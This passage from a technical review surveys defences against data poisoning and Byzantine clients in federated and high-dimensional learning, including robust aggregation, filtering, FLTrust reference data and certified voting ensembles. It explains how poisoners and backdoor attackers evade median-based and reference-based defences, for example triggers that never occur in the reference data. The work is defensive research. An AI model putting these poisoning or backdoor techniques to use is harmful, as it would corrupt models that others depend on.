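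The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. El-Mhamdi and colleagues introduce it by assuming that $\Delta$ grows like $\sqrt{D}$, as it would if every parameter varied by a fixed amount. For a model with $10^{12}$ parameters and one hostile user in a thousand, they conclude that the squared error cannot be kept below $10^6$. But the same assumption makes $\Delta^2$ equal to $10^{12}$, so the error is a thousandth of the radius, as it would be for a model with ten parameters.

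Whether such a small fraction matters depends on the length of the mean of the honest gradients. If those gradients largely agree, their mean is nearly as long as each of them, and an error of 0.1% is negligible. If they mostly cancel out, their mean may be shorter than the error, in which case the attackers determine which way the model moves.

The paper makes a similar argument about privacy. Under differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the result, the squared error of an estimated mean is at least on the order of $D\Delta^2/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $\Delta^2$ grows like $D$, an accurate result requires far more contributors ($n$) than parameters ($D$), and no model with trillions of parameters can have that many.

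### Why extra parameters help an attacker

In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024), who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, studied two simple models in which honest gradients do mostly cancel. Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of an example's features, with one parameter per feature, and logistic regression turns such a sum into the probability of a yes or no. The training set has $H$ honest and $P$ poisoned examples. The server computes a gradient for every example and combines them by taking their geometric median or by clipping and averaging them. Both rules prevent a minority of examples from controlling the combined gradient, but Hoang proved that a minority can still control the model.

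The attacker chooses a target model and tries to make it a stationary point, where the combined gradient is zero, so that training stops if it gets there. For linear regression, a simple way to attempt this is to draw features from the same distribution as everyone else's and label each example with the target model's prediction. These examples have no error at the target, so their gradients there are zero. Their features look normal, and only their labels follow the wrong rule.

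Since every gradient pulls on the geometric median with equal strength, the $P$ gradients at zero can hold it there against a combined pull of up to $P$. The attack therefore works if the honest gradients $g_h$, each scaled to length one, have a sum no longer than $P$:

$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h \rVert} \Bigr\rVert \le P$$

When a model has many parameters, the honest gradients have almost no direction in common. Two random directions in a plane are often fairly close, but in a million dimensions they are almost certainly nearly at right angles. In $D$ dimensions, a random vector of length one has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{D}$ along any given direction, including the direction in which the model ought to move. With a million parameters, each honest gradient therefore contributes only about a thousandth of its length to moving the model that way. The attacker's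 examples can all push the same way, so each can offset about a thousand honest ones. If the honest gradients also all pointed the same way, their sum would have length $H$, and the attacker would need as many examples as the honest users have.

Hoang proved that the sum is at most $13H/\sqrt{D}$ with high probability. Setting this equal to $P$ and solving for $D$ gives the condition

$$D \ge \frac{169\,H^2}{P^2}$$

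With one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters. The same calculation applies to clipping, where each poisoned gradient can cancel honest gradients up to the clipping threshold.

The constant 169 comes from cautious estimates in the proof. The average size of a random unit vector's component along a fixed direction is close to $0.8/\sqrt{D}$, but the proof uses an upper bound of $12/\sqrt{D}$. If there is enough honest data to make chance fluctuations negligible, using $0.8/\sqrt{D}$ instead lowers the threshold from 1.69 million parameters to about 6,400.

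### What the theorem assumes

The honest features must be isotropic, which means that they vary equally in every direction. Real data are far from isotropic, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values and words occur in familiar combinations. If honest gradients share some directions, they cancel less and the attacker needs more examples.

The theorem also covers only linear models. For neural networks, Hoang gives an informal argument that the threshold is multiplied by the number of possible labels. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 words, with 1% of its data poisoned, the threshold would be about a billion parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Hoang expects a proof to be very hard, because the gradients of a neural network are not isotropic and an attacker may not find an example that produces the gradient the attack needs. He also expects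 the real threshold to be higher.

Then there is the quantity of data. The theorem requires $H \ge 6272\,D\ln D$, which for 1.69 million parameters comes to about 150 billion honest examples. Large neural networks usually have far fewer examples per parameter. This condition matters less than it seems, because the central inequality in the proof holds without it. The attacker then needs

$$P \ge \frac{12H}{\sqrt{D}} + 56\sqrt{2H\ln D}$$

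For a model with a billion parameters and a billion honest examples, about 12 million poisoned examples (1.2%) are enough. With only 60,000 honest examples, the formula requires more poisoned examples than honest ones, so it is uninformative for small datasets.

The largest gap is that the theorem shows the attacker's target is a stationary point but does not show that training ever reaches it. In linear regression without errors in the honest labels, the true model is also a stationary point under the geometric median. All the honest gradients are zero there, and since they outnumber the poisoned ones, the geometric median of all the gradients is zero. Training therefore has at least two points where it can stop, and the theorem does not establish which one it will reach.

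### Training with fewer parameters

Hoang's remedy is to make models smaller, even if this discards useful information, because an attacker can't exploit parameters that have been removed. He tested this by training models under attack. In one set of experiments, he used 5,000 honest synthetic examples and varied the number of parameters, up to 5,000 for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. The server used the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median, and the attacker sent large false gradients chosen to push each training step away from the true model.

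Accuracy improved at first as the number of parameters grew, then fell until the trained model was worse than one with every parameter set to zero. The more poison there was, the fewer parameters the best model had. For linear regression with the trimmed mean, two false gradients among 5,002 did serious damage, although the theorem's threshold for that ratio is about a billion parameters. Some of the deterioration came from overfitting, since logistic regression with many parameters overfitted even without poison.

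Hoang found the same pattern on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. He passed each image through fixed random functions and trained a linear classifier on their outputs. Each function added ten parameters, so he could change the model's size without changing the data. In one setting, one gradient in each batch of 1,000 was false, which corresponds to 60 poisoned images among 60,000. On both datasets, the error on new images fell and then rose as the model grew, and the largest models did very badly with at most 1% poison.

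These experiments used different aggregation rules from the two in the theorem, which is evidence that the weakness extends beyond those two. However, they exaggerate what an attacker who can only supply images could do. The attacker in the experiments falsified gradients directly, and no real image could produce such extreme gradients because the features in the image experiments always lie between 0 and 1. The experiments also don't show whether the server should use a smaller model or a better aggregation rule.

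### Filtering out conspiracies

Statisticians have found better rules, whose error does not grow with the number of parameters $D$. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) survey them in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. Their survey begins with the weakness that Hoang exploits, which is that the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median can both be wrong by order $\varepsilon\sqrt{D}$ when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points is false.

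Suppose there are 10,000 parameters and honest points have a standard deviation of 1 in each. A typical honest point then lies about 100 from the mean. Attackers who control 1% of the points place all of theirs 100 from the mean in a single direction. None of these points is unusually far from the mean, but together they shift it by 1. The attack does show up in the variance of all the points along that direction, which rises from 1 to about 100.

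Attackers cannot avoid this trace. To shift the mean by $s$, their points must lie $s/\varepsilon$ away on average, which adds about $s^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance in that direction. False points scattered in random directions would leave no such trace, but they would also largely cancel out. The server therefore does not need to find every false point, only groups of points that pull together. The procedure, called filtering, works as follows:

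1. The server computes the mean of the points and their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of parameters varies together.
2. From this matrix it finds the direction in which the points vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest points could produce, the server returns the mean and stops.
4. Otherwise it measures how far each point lies along that direction and removes the most distant ones, or gives them less weight.
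5. It starts again with what remains.

The fourth step also removes some honest points. Each pass provably removes more false points than honest ones, and *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) shows that the total share of honest points removed stays proportional to $\varepsilon$. If honest points vary by at most $\sigma$ in every direction, the final error is of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ regardless of the number of parameters, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

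Filtering removes the false stationary points in Hoang's setting when $\varepsilon$ is small. In linear regression with standard normal features and no errors in the honest labels, if a model differs from the true one by a vector $u$, the honest gradients have mean $u$ and variance at most $2\lVert u\rVert^2$ in any direction. The filter's error is then at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\lVert u\rVert$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, this is less than $\lVert u\rVert$, so the filtered gradient can be zero only at the true model.

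*Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) gives a stronger result for the same kind of features. Its algorithm estimates the true model with an error of about $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times the noise in the labels, using roughly $D/\varepsilon^2$ examples. If 1% of the data is poisoned, that is 10,000 examples per parameter, fewer than Hoang's theorem assumes. Defence is therefore possible for high-dimensional linear regression on plentiful data of this kind, although Hoang suggested that it might be hopeless in high dimension, perhaps under any reasonable aggregation rule. His theorem shows a weakness in two popular rules but doesn't establish a limit on learning in general.

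### What filtering costs

The guarantee for data with bounded variance requires about $D/\varepsilon$ points. For a model with $D$ = 1.69 million parameters and $\varepsilon$ = 1% poison, that is about 170 million examples, which the web can supply. But the server must filter gradients at every training step, and each gradient contains one number per parameter. Storing one gradient per example would take about $3\times10^{14}$ numbers. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) adapts the filter to data that arrive one point at a time, so the server doesn't have to store them all at once. For normally distributed data, *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) reduces the running time to little more than the time it takes to read the data.

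In federated learning the points are clients' updates, and there are far too few of them. A keyboard model with ten million parameters would need about a billion updates per round, whereas each Gboard round had 6,500. Even if every client is honest and differs from the others only by random noise, chance alone makes the measured variance in the widest direction about 1,600 times its true value. Colluding clients could go undetected within that excess variance. The server must also see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

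*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) describes an earlier fast algorithm for normally distributed features. The algorithm's error grows with the features' condition number, a measure of how unequally they vary in different directions. When the pattern of variation is unknown, the best achievable trade-off between the amount of data, robustness and error is an open question even for such well-behaved data, according to the paper.

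The filter's guarantee is consistent with the lower bound of Bareilles and colleagues, who proved that the squared error of any rule can reach $f/(n-2f)$ times the total variance of the honest updates, which normally grows with the size of the model. The worst case behind their bound places all the updates on a single line, as does the example with the thousand clients. On a line, the total variance equals the variance in the widest direction. If honest updates vary equally in all $D$ directions, the widest direction has only $1/D$ of the total variance, and the filter's error depends on the variance in that direction.

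High dimension is therefore a serious obstacle only when data is scarce or honest people differ by group. Random noise spreads over all directions, whereas differences between groups are concentrated in a few, because everyone who writes in Portuguese, for example, moves a language model in roughly the same way. If Portuguese speakers are a small minority, their updates create high variance in one direction, as a conspiracy would, and the filter may remove them. Progress in robust statistics thus weakens El-Mhamdi and colleagues' emphasis on the number of parameters more than it weakens their third premise, that users differ fundamentally.

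### Smaller updates, full-sized models

Two papers from 2026 apply dimension reduction to federated learning, but for a different purpose from Hoang's. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues) uses it to reduce the server's work. Rules such as Krum and the geometric median depend only on the distances between updates, and a random projection to far fewer dimensions roughly preserves those distances. The server projects every update, computes each client's weight from the projections, and applies the weights to the full updates. For 100 clients, about 8,000 numbers per update are enough to keep squared distances within 50% of their true values with 99% probability, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion.

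The method has a larger error bound. With a distortion of up to 50%, the part of the bound due to Byzantine clients triples, and another part remains even without such clients. The method does not work for the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median, because a projection mixes all the parameters. However, Zuo and colleagues report that the server runs orders of magnitude faster at similar accuracy.

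In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026), the clients themselves send projected updates, which reduces communication. The server scores each update by how well it agrees with a gradient computed on trusted data. In a test on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, six of which had swapped their labels, an image classifier reached 83.8% accuracy with updates compressed to a tenth of their size. It reached only 54.6% when clients instead sent a random tenth of the values in their updates, because a random selection does not reliably preserve the agreement between two gradients. Compression has a drawback here too, since the theorem requires smaller training steps the more the clients compress.

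Neither method makes the model smaller, so neither gives the protection that Hoang sought. In the first, the server still adds full-length updates to the model. In the second, each round can change the model only within a small random set of directions, but the server draws a new set every round, so an attacker can still reach every parameter over the training run.

### Guerraoui's two answers

El Mhamdi and Hoang both worked with Guerraoui on trustworthy AI without trusted data, as EPFL notes, so the "yes" of 2025 and the "impossible" of 2022 come from the same circle of researchers. The theorems behind the two answers are compatible. Even according to the 2022 paper, learning can be made secure when most users are honest, all honest data come from one distribution and each user supplies plenty of data. The rules of Guerraoui's group work best under these same conditions. When honest users'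 data differ, the group's own theorems show that an error remains however long the model is trained.

The two answers conflict if the "yes" is as broad as EPFL presents it. Its article opens with large language models and describes AI that gathers data "from all over the world", including the internet. No theorem supports a yes for models of that size trained on such data, and Guerraoui co-wrote a paper that argues for a no. The 2022 paper even questions his premise that most data is good. It points out that real users write hate speech and misinformation that a model should not learn, and that generative AI makes fake accounts so cheap that attackers may not remain a minority.

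His recent work is also more hopeful about privacy. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) report that privacy and robustness can coexist "without sacrificing utility", whereas the 2022 paper describes an inescapable trade-off between security and accuracy. Both may be right, because the newer result is based on standard benchmarks and the older claim concerns models with up to trillions of parameters.

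In practice the two positions lead to similar advice, because the 2022 paper also calls for certification. Under its proposal, regulators would treat large models as non-compliant with the law until independent agencies had approved them.

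## The case for a small set of trusted examples

Every guarantee described so far fails when half of the clients are Byzantine. One remedy is to give the server its own small set of examples that its staff have checked. These reference data are usually too few to train a good model, but the server can use them to evaluate what the clients send. This can work even when most clients are hostile.

### A short list and a few checked points

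*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers datasets in which only a fraction $\alpha$ of the points is good and the rest may be anything. If $\alpha = 0.1$, an attacker can arrange the bad points in nine groups, each a copy of the good group moved somewhere else. The data then contain ten equally plausible answers. A method could return all ten, but no method can determine which is right.

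A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return at most $m$ answers, at least one of which is within a stated error of the truth. In semi-verified learning, the algorithm receives the same untrusted data plus $k$ verified points and must return a single answer.

The simplest example is estimating a mean $\mu$ when the good points are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2, Charikar and colleagues can produce a list of candidates $\hat\mu_1, \dots, \hat\mu_m$ with

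$$m \le \frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_j \lVert \hat\mu_j - \mu \rVert \le C\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha\,\varepsilon}}$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the list has at most 20 candidates, and the best is within $7.7\,C\sigma$ of the truth. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.09$ shortens the list to ten, the fewest possible, but the error bound rises to $18\,C\sigma$.

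The error does not grow with the number of parameters, but the data must include at least about as many good points as parameters. With a million parameters, a typical good point lies $1{,}000\,\sigma$ from the mean, so a candidate within a few dozen $\sigma$ is a far better estimate than any single good point.

To find the candidates, the algorithm gives every data point its own estimate but keeps all the estimates within one small ellipse. Bad points can affect the good ones only by changing the ellipse's shape, and the algorithm removes points that change it a lot as outliers. It then sorts the remaining estimates into clusters and repeats the procedure on each. Bad points that resemble the good ones do little harm, and those that differ a lot form their own cluster, which adds one wrong candidate to the list.

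A few verified points are enough to choose from the list. Suppose two candidates are $50\,\sigma$ apart and one of them is close to the truth. A verified point may be $1{,}000\,\sigma$ from both, but along the line joining them it varies by only about $\sigma$, so it will almost certainly be nearer to the right one. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified points needed to grow only like $\log m$. Conversely, anyone with a method that needs two verified points can produce a list by running it on 100 random pairs of untrusted points. If $\alpha = 0.1$, at least one pair is likely to be good, so the list probably contains a good answer.

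The theory covers only convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training can get stuck, so it excludes neural networks. Its bound can be uninformative even for a linear classifier, because it permits an excess loss of the order of $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about 3.2 for $\alpha = 0.1$, while a classifier with all its parameters at zero has a loss of about 0.69.

### Comparing each update with the server's own

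For neural networks, a server can use reference data to judge the updates in each round of training. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed the following procedure:

1. The server sends out the current model, and each client $i$ returns an update $g_i$ as usual.
2. The server computes its own update $g_0$ from the reference data.
3. It gives each client a trust score $t_i$, the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The server sets negative scores to zero.
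4. It rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0) and three clients send (0.8, 0.6), (−3, 0) and (0, 5). Their cosines with the server's update are 0.8, −1 and 0, so FLTrust counts only the first client. That client's update already has length 1, so the result is (0.8, 0.6). The plain mean would be about (−0.73, 1.87), which is twice as long as the server's update and points partly against it. FLTrust's result can't be longer than the server's update or point against it, however many clients are malicious, because it is a weighted mean of updates that all have the server's length and lie within 90 degrees of its direction.

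In the main tests, 20% of the clients were malicious and the server had 100 reference examples. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, FLTrust misclassified 18% of images without attackers and 20% under an attack tailored to it. Under the same attack, the trimmed mean had an error of 69% and the coordinate-wise median 82%. Depending on the dataset, FLTrust withstood tailored attacks by 40% to 60% of clients. It also benefited from the clients' data. On MNIST digits spread unevenly among the clients, FLTrust had an error of 5%, compared with 21% for a model trained on the reference examples alone.

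Cao and colleagues also tested variants of the method. When they kept negative scores, the error on the same digits rose to 28% even without attackers. Including the server's own update in the average with a score of 1 raised the error under the tailored attack from 6% to 94%.

The scores are less reliable when the reference set is small, because a gradient computed from few examples is noisy and honest clients' updates may have a low cosine similarity with it. Suppose 80 honest clients score 0.1 each, and 20 attackers who know the server's update mix it with a harmful direction and score 0.7 each. The attackers' scores total 14 and the honest clients' total 8, so the attackers have most of the weight. In the tests, the tailored attack did little damage even though the attackers were assumed to know the server's update, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. FLTrust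 also requires the server to see each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

### Testing what an update does to the loss

The server could instead try each update on the current model, measure the loss on the reference data and discard the updates that raise it most. Several of the FLTrust researchers proposed this earlier, but Cao and colleagues report that it is often ineffective.

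For very short steps, this test agrees with the sign of the cosine, because an update lowers the reference loss if it points less than 90 degrees away from the server's. A long update can overshoot and raise the loss even if its direction is good. The score that Shestakov and colleagues use in their work on compressed updates takes account of this. If $F_0$ is the loss on the reference data, $g_i$ the gradient that client $i$ sends, $\eta$ the learning rate and $L$ a limit on how fast the gradient of $F_0$ can change, the score is

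$$\theta_i = \langle \nabla F_0(w),\, g_i\rangle - \frac{L\eta}{2}\lVert g_i\rVert^2$$

A step along $g_i$ lowers the reference loss by at least $\eta\,\theta_i$, so the server uses only gradients with a positive score $\theta_i$. Suppose the server's gradient is (1, 0), $L\eta$ is 0.1 and a client sends (3, 10). The score's first term is 3 and the term subtracted from it is 5.45, so the score is −2.45 and the server rejects the gradient. FLTrust would have shortened the gradient and kept it with a small weight.

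Shestakov and colleagues proved a guarantee for this kind of method that requires only one honest client. It assumes that the reference gradient is never too far from the honest mean gradient $\nabla F_H$:

$$\lVert \nabla F_0(w) - \nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2 \le a + b\,\lVert \nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2, \qquad b < 1$$

Without compression, and with enough rounds of sufficiently short steps, the average squared honest gradient falls to about $2a/(1-b)$ or less. This limit depends on how well the reference data represent the honest clients. A larger share of attackers slows training but does not raise the limit. Differences among honest clients don't raise it either, although they did in the guarantees for median-like rules.

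However, the theorem does not show that the clients contribute anything. If the server trained on its reference data alone until $\nabla F_0$ was zero, the assumption itself would limit the squared honest gradient to $a/(1-b)$, half the theorem's bound. The evidence that clients help comes from experiments, such as Cao and colleagues' comparison of FLTrust with a model trained on the reference examples alone.

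### Learning from sources that are partly corrupt

Reference data are not always necessary, because knowing which examples came from the same source can also help limit the effect of false data. Suppose honest phone users choose each of two words half the time, but 10% of users are attackers who always report the first word. If each user contributes 100 choices, pooling them all puts the first word's share at 55%. The server could instead calculate the share for each user and take the median. Honest users' shares typically lie within about five percentage points of 50%, so the attackers shift the median only to about 50.7%. With 10,000 choices per user, the honest shares would be ten times closer together, and the attackers would shift the median by about 0.07 points.

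Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, proved how far this can go. If $f$ of $n$ users are malicious, each user contributes $s$ examples and honest users' word frequencies lie within a distance $\omega$ of a common pattern, the best achievable error is of the order of

$$\omega + \frac{f}{n\sqrt{s}}$$

Even infinitely many users would not reduce this limit. More data from each user reduces the second term but not the first, which comes from differences among honest users. Their proof that an algorithm can reach the limit requires fewer than one malicious user in 900. Their algorithms also needed either a running time exponential in the number of words or an enormous number of users. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) describes a later algorithm that needs only a polynomial number of samples.

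In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020), Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues extended the idea to prediction in general. In a single pooled dataset, an attacker who corrupts a fixed share of the examples can keep the error above a certain level however much data there is. They proved that a learner can overcome this if it keeps the sources separate, fewer than half are corrupt, and all honest sources draw from the same distribution. For each pair of sources, their method looks for the model whose loss differs most between them. It keeps a source if this difference is small between that source and at least half of the others, since at least one of those must be honest. It then pools the sources it kept and trains on them.

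The error has the same two main terms as the bound of Yin and colleagues, so honest parties gain from pooling their data. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that if the share of corrupt sources is fixed, the error can approach its minimum only if each source supplies more and more data, however many sources there are. They did not consider the computing cost, and finding the most revealing model for every pair of sources is hard when the models are as complex as neural networks.

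When most sources may be corrupt, comparing them with one another no longer works. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with a small reference set instead. If $d_i$ is the largest difference in loss between source $i$ and the reference set, and $m_i$ the number of examples from source $i$, they choose weights $v_i$ that add up to one and minimise

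$$\sum_i v_i\,d_i + \lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{m_i}}$$

The first term shifts weight toward sources that resemble the reference set, and the second spreads the weight over as much data as possible. The reference set counts as a source too. When $\lambda$ is very small, the method trains on the reference set alone, and when $\lambda$ is very large, it gives all the data equal weight.

They tested this on animal photographs divided into 60 sources of 500 each, one of them the reference set. They corrupted some or all of the other 59 in six ways, such as shuffling labels or blurring images, and trained models to recognise 85 attributes such as "black". With 50 sources corrupted, the method did significantly better than training on the reference set alone in 442 of the 510 combinations of attribute and corruption, and never significantly worse. With all 59 corrupted, it did as well as training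 on the reference set alone. However, the corruption followed fixed procedures, and the theory behind the method assumes that an attacker can choose the distribution of a source's examples but not the individual examples.

Gains were smaller when the sources were honest but different. On reviews of 957 Amazon products, with 100 reference reviews for the product in question, the method misclassified 28.9% of reviews, compared with 30.1% when training on the reference reviews alone and 31.2% when training on all the data pooled together.

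### How much reference data is enough

Konstantinov and Lampert left this question open, and later experiments have given different answers. Cao and colleagues varied FLTrust's reference set from 50 to 500 examples on MNIST and found only slight gains beyond 100. In *GuardFed* (2025), both accuracy and a measure of fairness between groups of people improved as the server's data grew from 1% to 10% of the whole dataset. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), Xiao, Zhu and colleagues used 3,000 examples by default and found that accuracy fell with smaller sets. Their 40 clients shared CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so each held about 1,250 on average, less than half as many as the server.

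These figures are far above the handful of verified points in the theory of Charikar and colleagues, partly because the task is harder. They use verified points only to choose between finished candidates, while in federated training the reference data must provide a usable direction for every one of what may be thousands of steps.

The mix of examples can matter more than their number. Cao and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test with reference sets of 100 images in which one of the ten classes was over-represented. In a balanced set, each class would make up 10% of the images, and a model that guessed at random would have an error rate of 90%.

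| Share of reference images from one class | Error without attackers | Error under the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

When one class makes up 80% of the reference set, the other nine have about two images each, and FLTrust fails even when every client is honest. Plain averaging, which uses no reference set, had an error of 16% without attackers, so a badly chosen reference set can do more harm than having none. At 40% and 60%, the imbalance has almost no noticeable effect until someone attacks. Mouri and colleagues found a similar pattern on shopping records, where raising the share of one class from 10% to 90% roughly doubled the damage from an attack by 20% of the clients.

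Collecting a balanced set is easy for handwritten digits, but for a phone keyboard nobody knows the right proportions in advance. According to Cao and colleagues, Google had its employees type on Gboard to create such data, but employees may not write like the public. In *FL-OA* (2026), an outside auditor holds the reference data because many servers have no clean set, but the auditor's data can differ from the clients' just as a server's can. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) tests servers that have only synthetic examples or images from another dataset. Its synthetic data show each letter in only one case, while the clients' data include both capitals and small letters.

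The reference data may also be corrupt, for example if the server's staff collect them from the internet or an insider tampers with them. Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may then fail. When Xiao and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of their reference set, accuracy declined. With 5% corrupted, their method was about as accurate as FLTrust with a clean set.

### Honest clients and hidden behaviour outside the reference data

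In the example with three clients, FLTrust discarded the update (0, 5). Suppose the second parameter matters only for a dialect missing from the reference data. The server's own update then leaves that parameter unchanged, and an honest client whose data are mostly in that dialect may send exactly (0, 5). FLTrust gives this update a score of zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

Xiao and colleagues try to avoid this by correcting updates instead of discarding them. They rescale each update to the length of the server's update, then mix the two. In their experiments on attacks, the server's update gets a share of $(1-\cos)/2$. The update (0, 5) has a cosine of 0, so it becomes (0.5, 0.5), halfway between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The update (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.82, 0.54), and (−3, 0) becomes (1, 0), the server's own update. The average of the three is about (0.77, 0.35).

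Under a simple attack in which 30% of the clients reversed their updates, this method was about 10 to 13 percentage points more accurate than FLTrust on CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data. The method lost accuracy when Xiao and colleagues removed three classes from the reference set, but it was still more accurate than FLTrust with a complete set. They also proved that training converges with any share of attackers, as long as honest updates agree on average with the direction of the server's update and the ratio of their lengths to its length stays within fixed limits.

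The correction makes the model depend more on the reference data. Whatever a client sends, its corrected update moves the model at least half as far in the server's direction as the server's own update would. The correction also gives attackers more opportunity to influence the model. A malicious client that sends (0, 5) is treated the same as the honest dialect user, because the reference data contain nothing that could distinguish them.

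Backdoors exploit the same weakness. Suppose the second parameter responds only to an attacker's trigger, which never occurs in the reference data. The client that sent (0.8, 0.6) could then be the attacker, and FLTrust would adopt its update in full. A loss test would not help, because changing that parameter does not affect the loss on clean examples. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained by plain averaging misclassified only 2% of ordinary test images but produced the attacker's chosen output every time the trigger was present.

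FLTrust reduced the success rate of that backdoor attack to 3% or less on all six datasets. The attack multiplies the backdoored updates by the number of clients so that averaging does not dilute them, and FLTrust's rescaling undoes the multiplication. Cao and colleagues' tailored attack aimed only to raise the overall error, so their tests do not show how well FLTrust would work against a backdoor designed to stay close to the server's update.

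## The case for limiting what any client can change

Medians, filters and reference data all rely on some difference between false updates and honest ones. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in honest data may leave no such difference. Some researchers therefore limit the effect of every contribution instead of trying to tell good data from bad. They aim for certificates, which are proofs that a few contributors cannot change a given prediction.

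### Voting among models that share no data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) developed the voting method mentioned earlier, in which each model learns from a separate group of examples. They assign each example to a group based only on that example. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of groups, and use the remainder as the group's number. An attacker who inserts examples therefore cannot change which groups the other examples go into. They also sort the examples within each group and fix the random numbers used in training, so that an untouched group always produces the same model.

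Inserting or deleting one example changes one group, and so at most one vote. At worst that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. If answer $a$ has $v_a$ votes, it survives $f$ such changes as long as, for every rival answer $b$ with $v_b$ votes,

$$v_a - f > v_b + f$$

If 50 groups vote 35 to 15, nine corrupted groups can narrow the result to 26 to 24 at worst, but ten can produce a tie at 25. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so ten corrupted groups can change the answer only if the losing class has the lower number.

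The proof holds for neural networks and covers backdoors because it assumes nothing about the models and allows a corrupted group's model to be arbitrarily bad. For backdoors, the certificate applies to an input that already carries the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) specifies that this requires a trigger that does not fool models trained on clean data.

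Altering an example can count as two changes, because the old version leaves one group and the new version may enter another. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers only four altered examples.

Splitting the data into more groups gives more votes but leaves less data for each model. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The last column gives the number of training images that can be inserted or deleted while at least half of the test images are provably still classified correctly.

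| Groups | Images per group | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |

Nine changes amount to 0.018% of the data. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from few examples, so splitting MNIST into 1,200 groups of 50 images still gave 96% accuracy, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 448 changes.

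The method works much better when attackers can falsify only the labels, as is the case with dishonest annotators. Every model can then learn visual features from all the images, and only the labels need to be split into groups. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, this version was 89% accurate, and 392 false labels could not change its predictions for half the test images.

Counting votes this way is pessimistic because it assumes that a single false example can corrupt a whole model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many false labels each model can tolerate. With robust models, a few large groups then gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. The calculation works only for very wide neural networks, and only against false labels. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic)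 Finite Aggregation* (2022) had already strengthened the guarantees by using each example to train several models, chosen according to a fixed pattern.

### Splitting by client

In federated learning a single client may hold any number of examples, so one attacker could place a false example in every group. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead assigns whole clients to groups. The server computes each client's group from its user ID, which the client cannot change after registering. Each group then runs its own federated training, with plain averaging or any other aggregation rule, and a vote among the resulting models decides each prediction.

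The inequality stays the same, but $f$ now counts malicious clients. It no longer matters how many examples such a client holds, or whether it poisons its data or falsifies its updates, since the proof already allows a corrupted group's model to be anything. The number of accounts still matters, because somebody who registers 100 fake phones counts as 100 clients.

In one test, 1,000 clients shared MNIST evenly and formed 500 groups of about two. With 100 malicious clients, the method provably classified 81% of test images correctly, meaning the right answer led by about 200 votes or more on those images. When the digits were spread less evenly, the figure was 74%. A single model trained by plain averaging is not guaranteed to classify any test image correctly once one client is malicious.

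Cao and colleagues also tried drawing groups at random, so that one client can belong to several groups and two attackers can land in the same one. If 100 of 1,000 clients are attackers, 19% of all possible pairs contain at least one attacker, compared with up to 20% when the clients are split into 500 separate pairs. The gain is small, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic because the server can train models for only a sample of the possible pairs.

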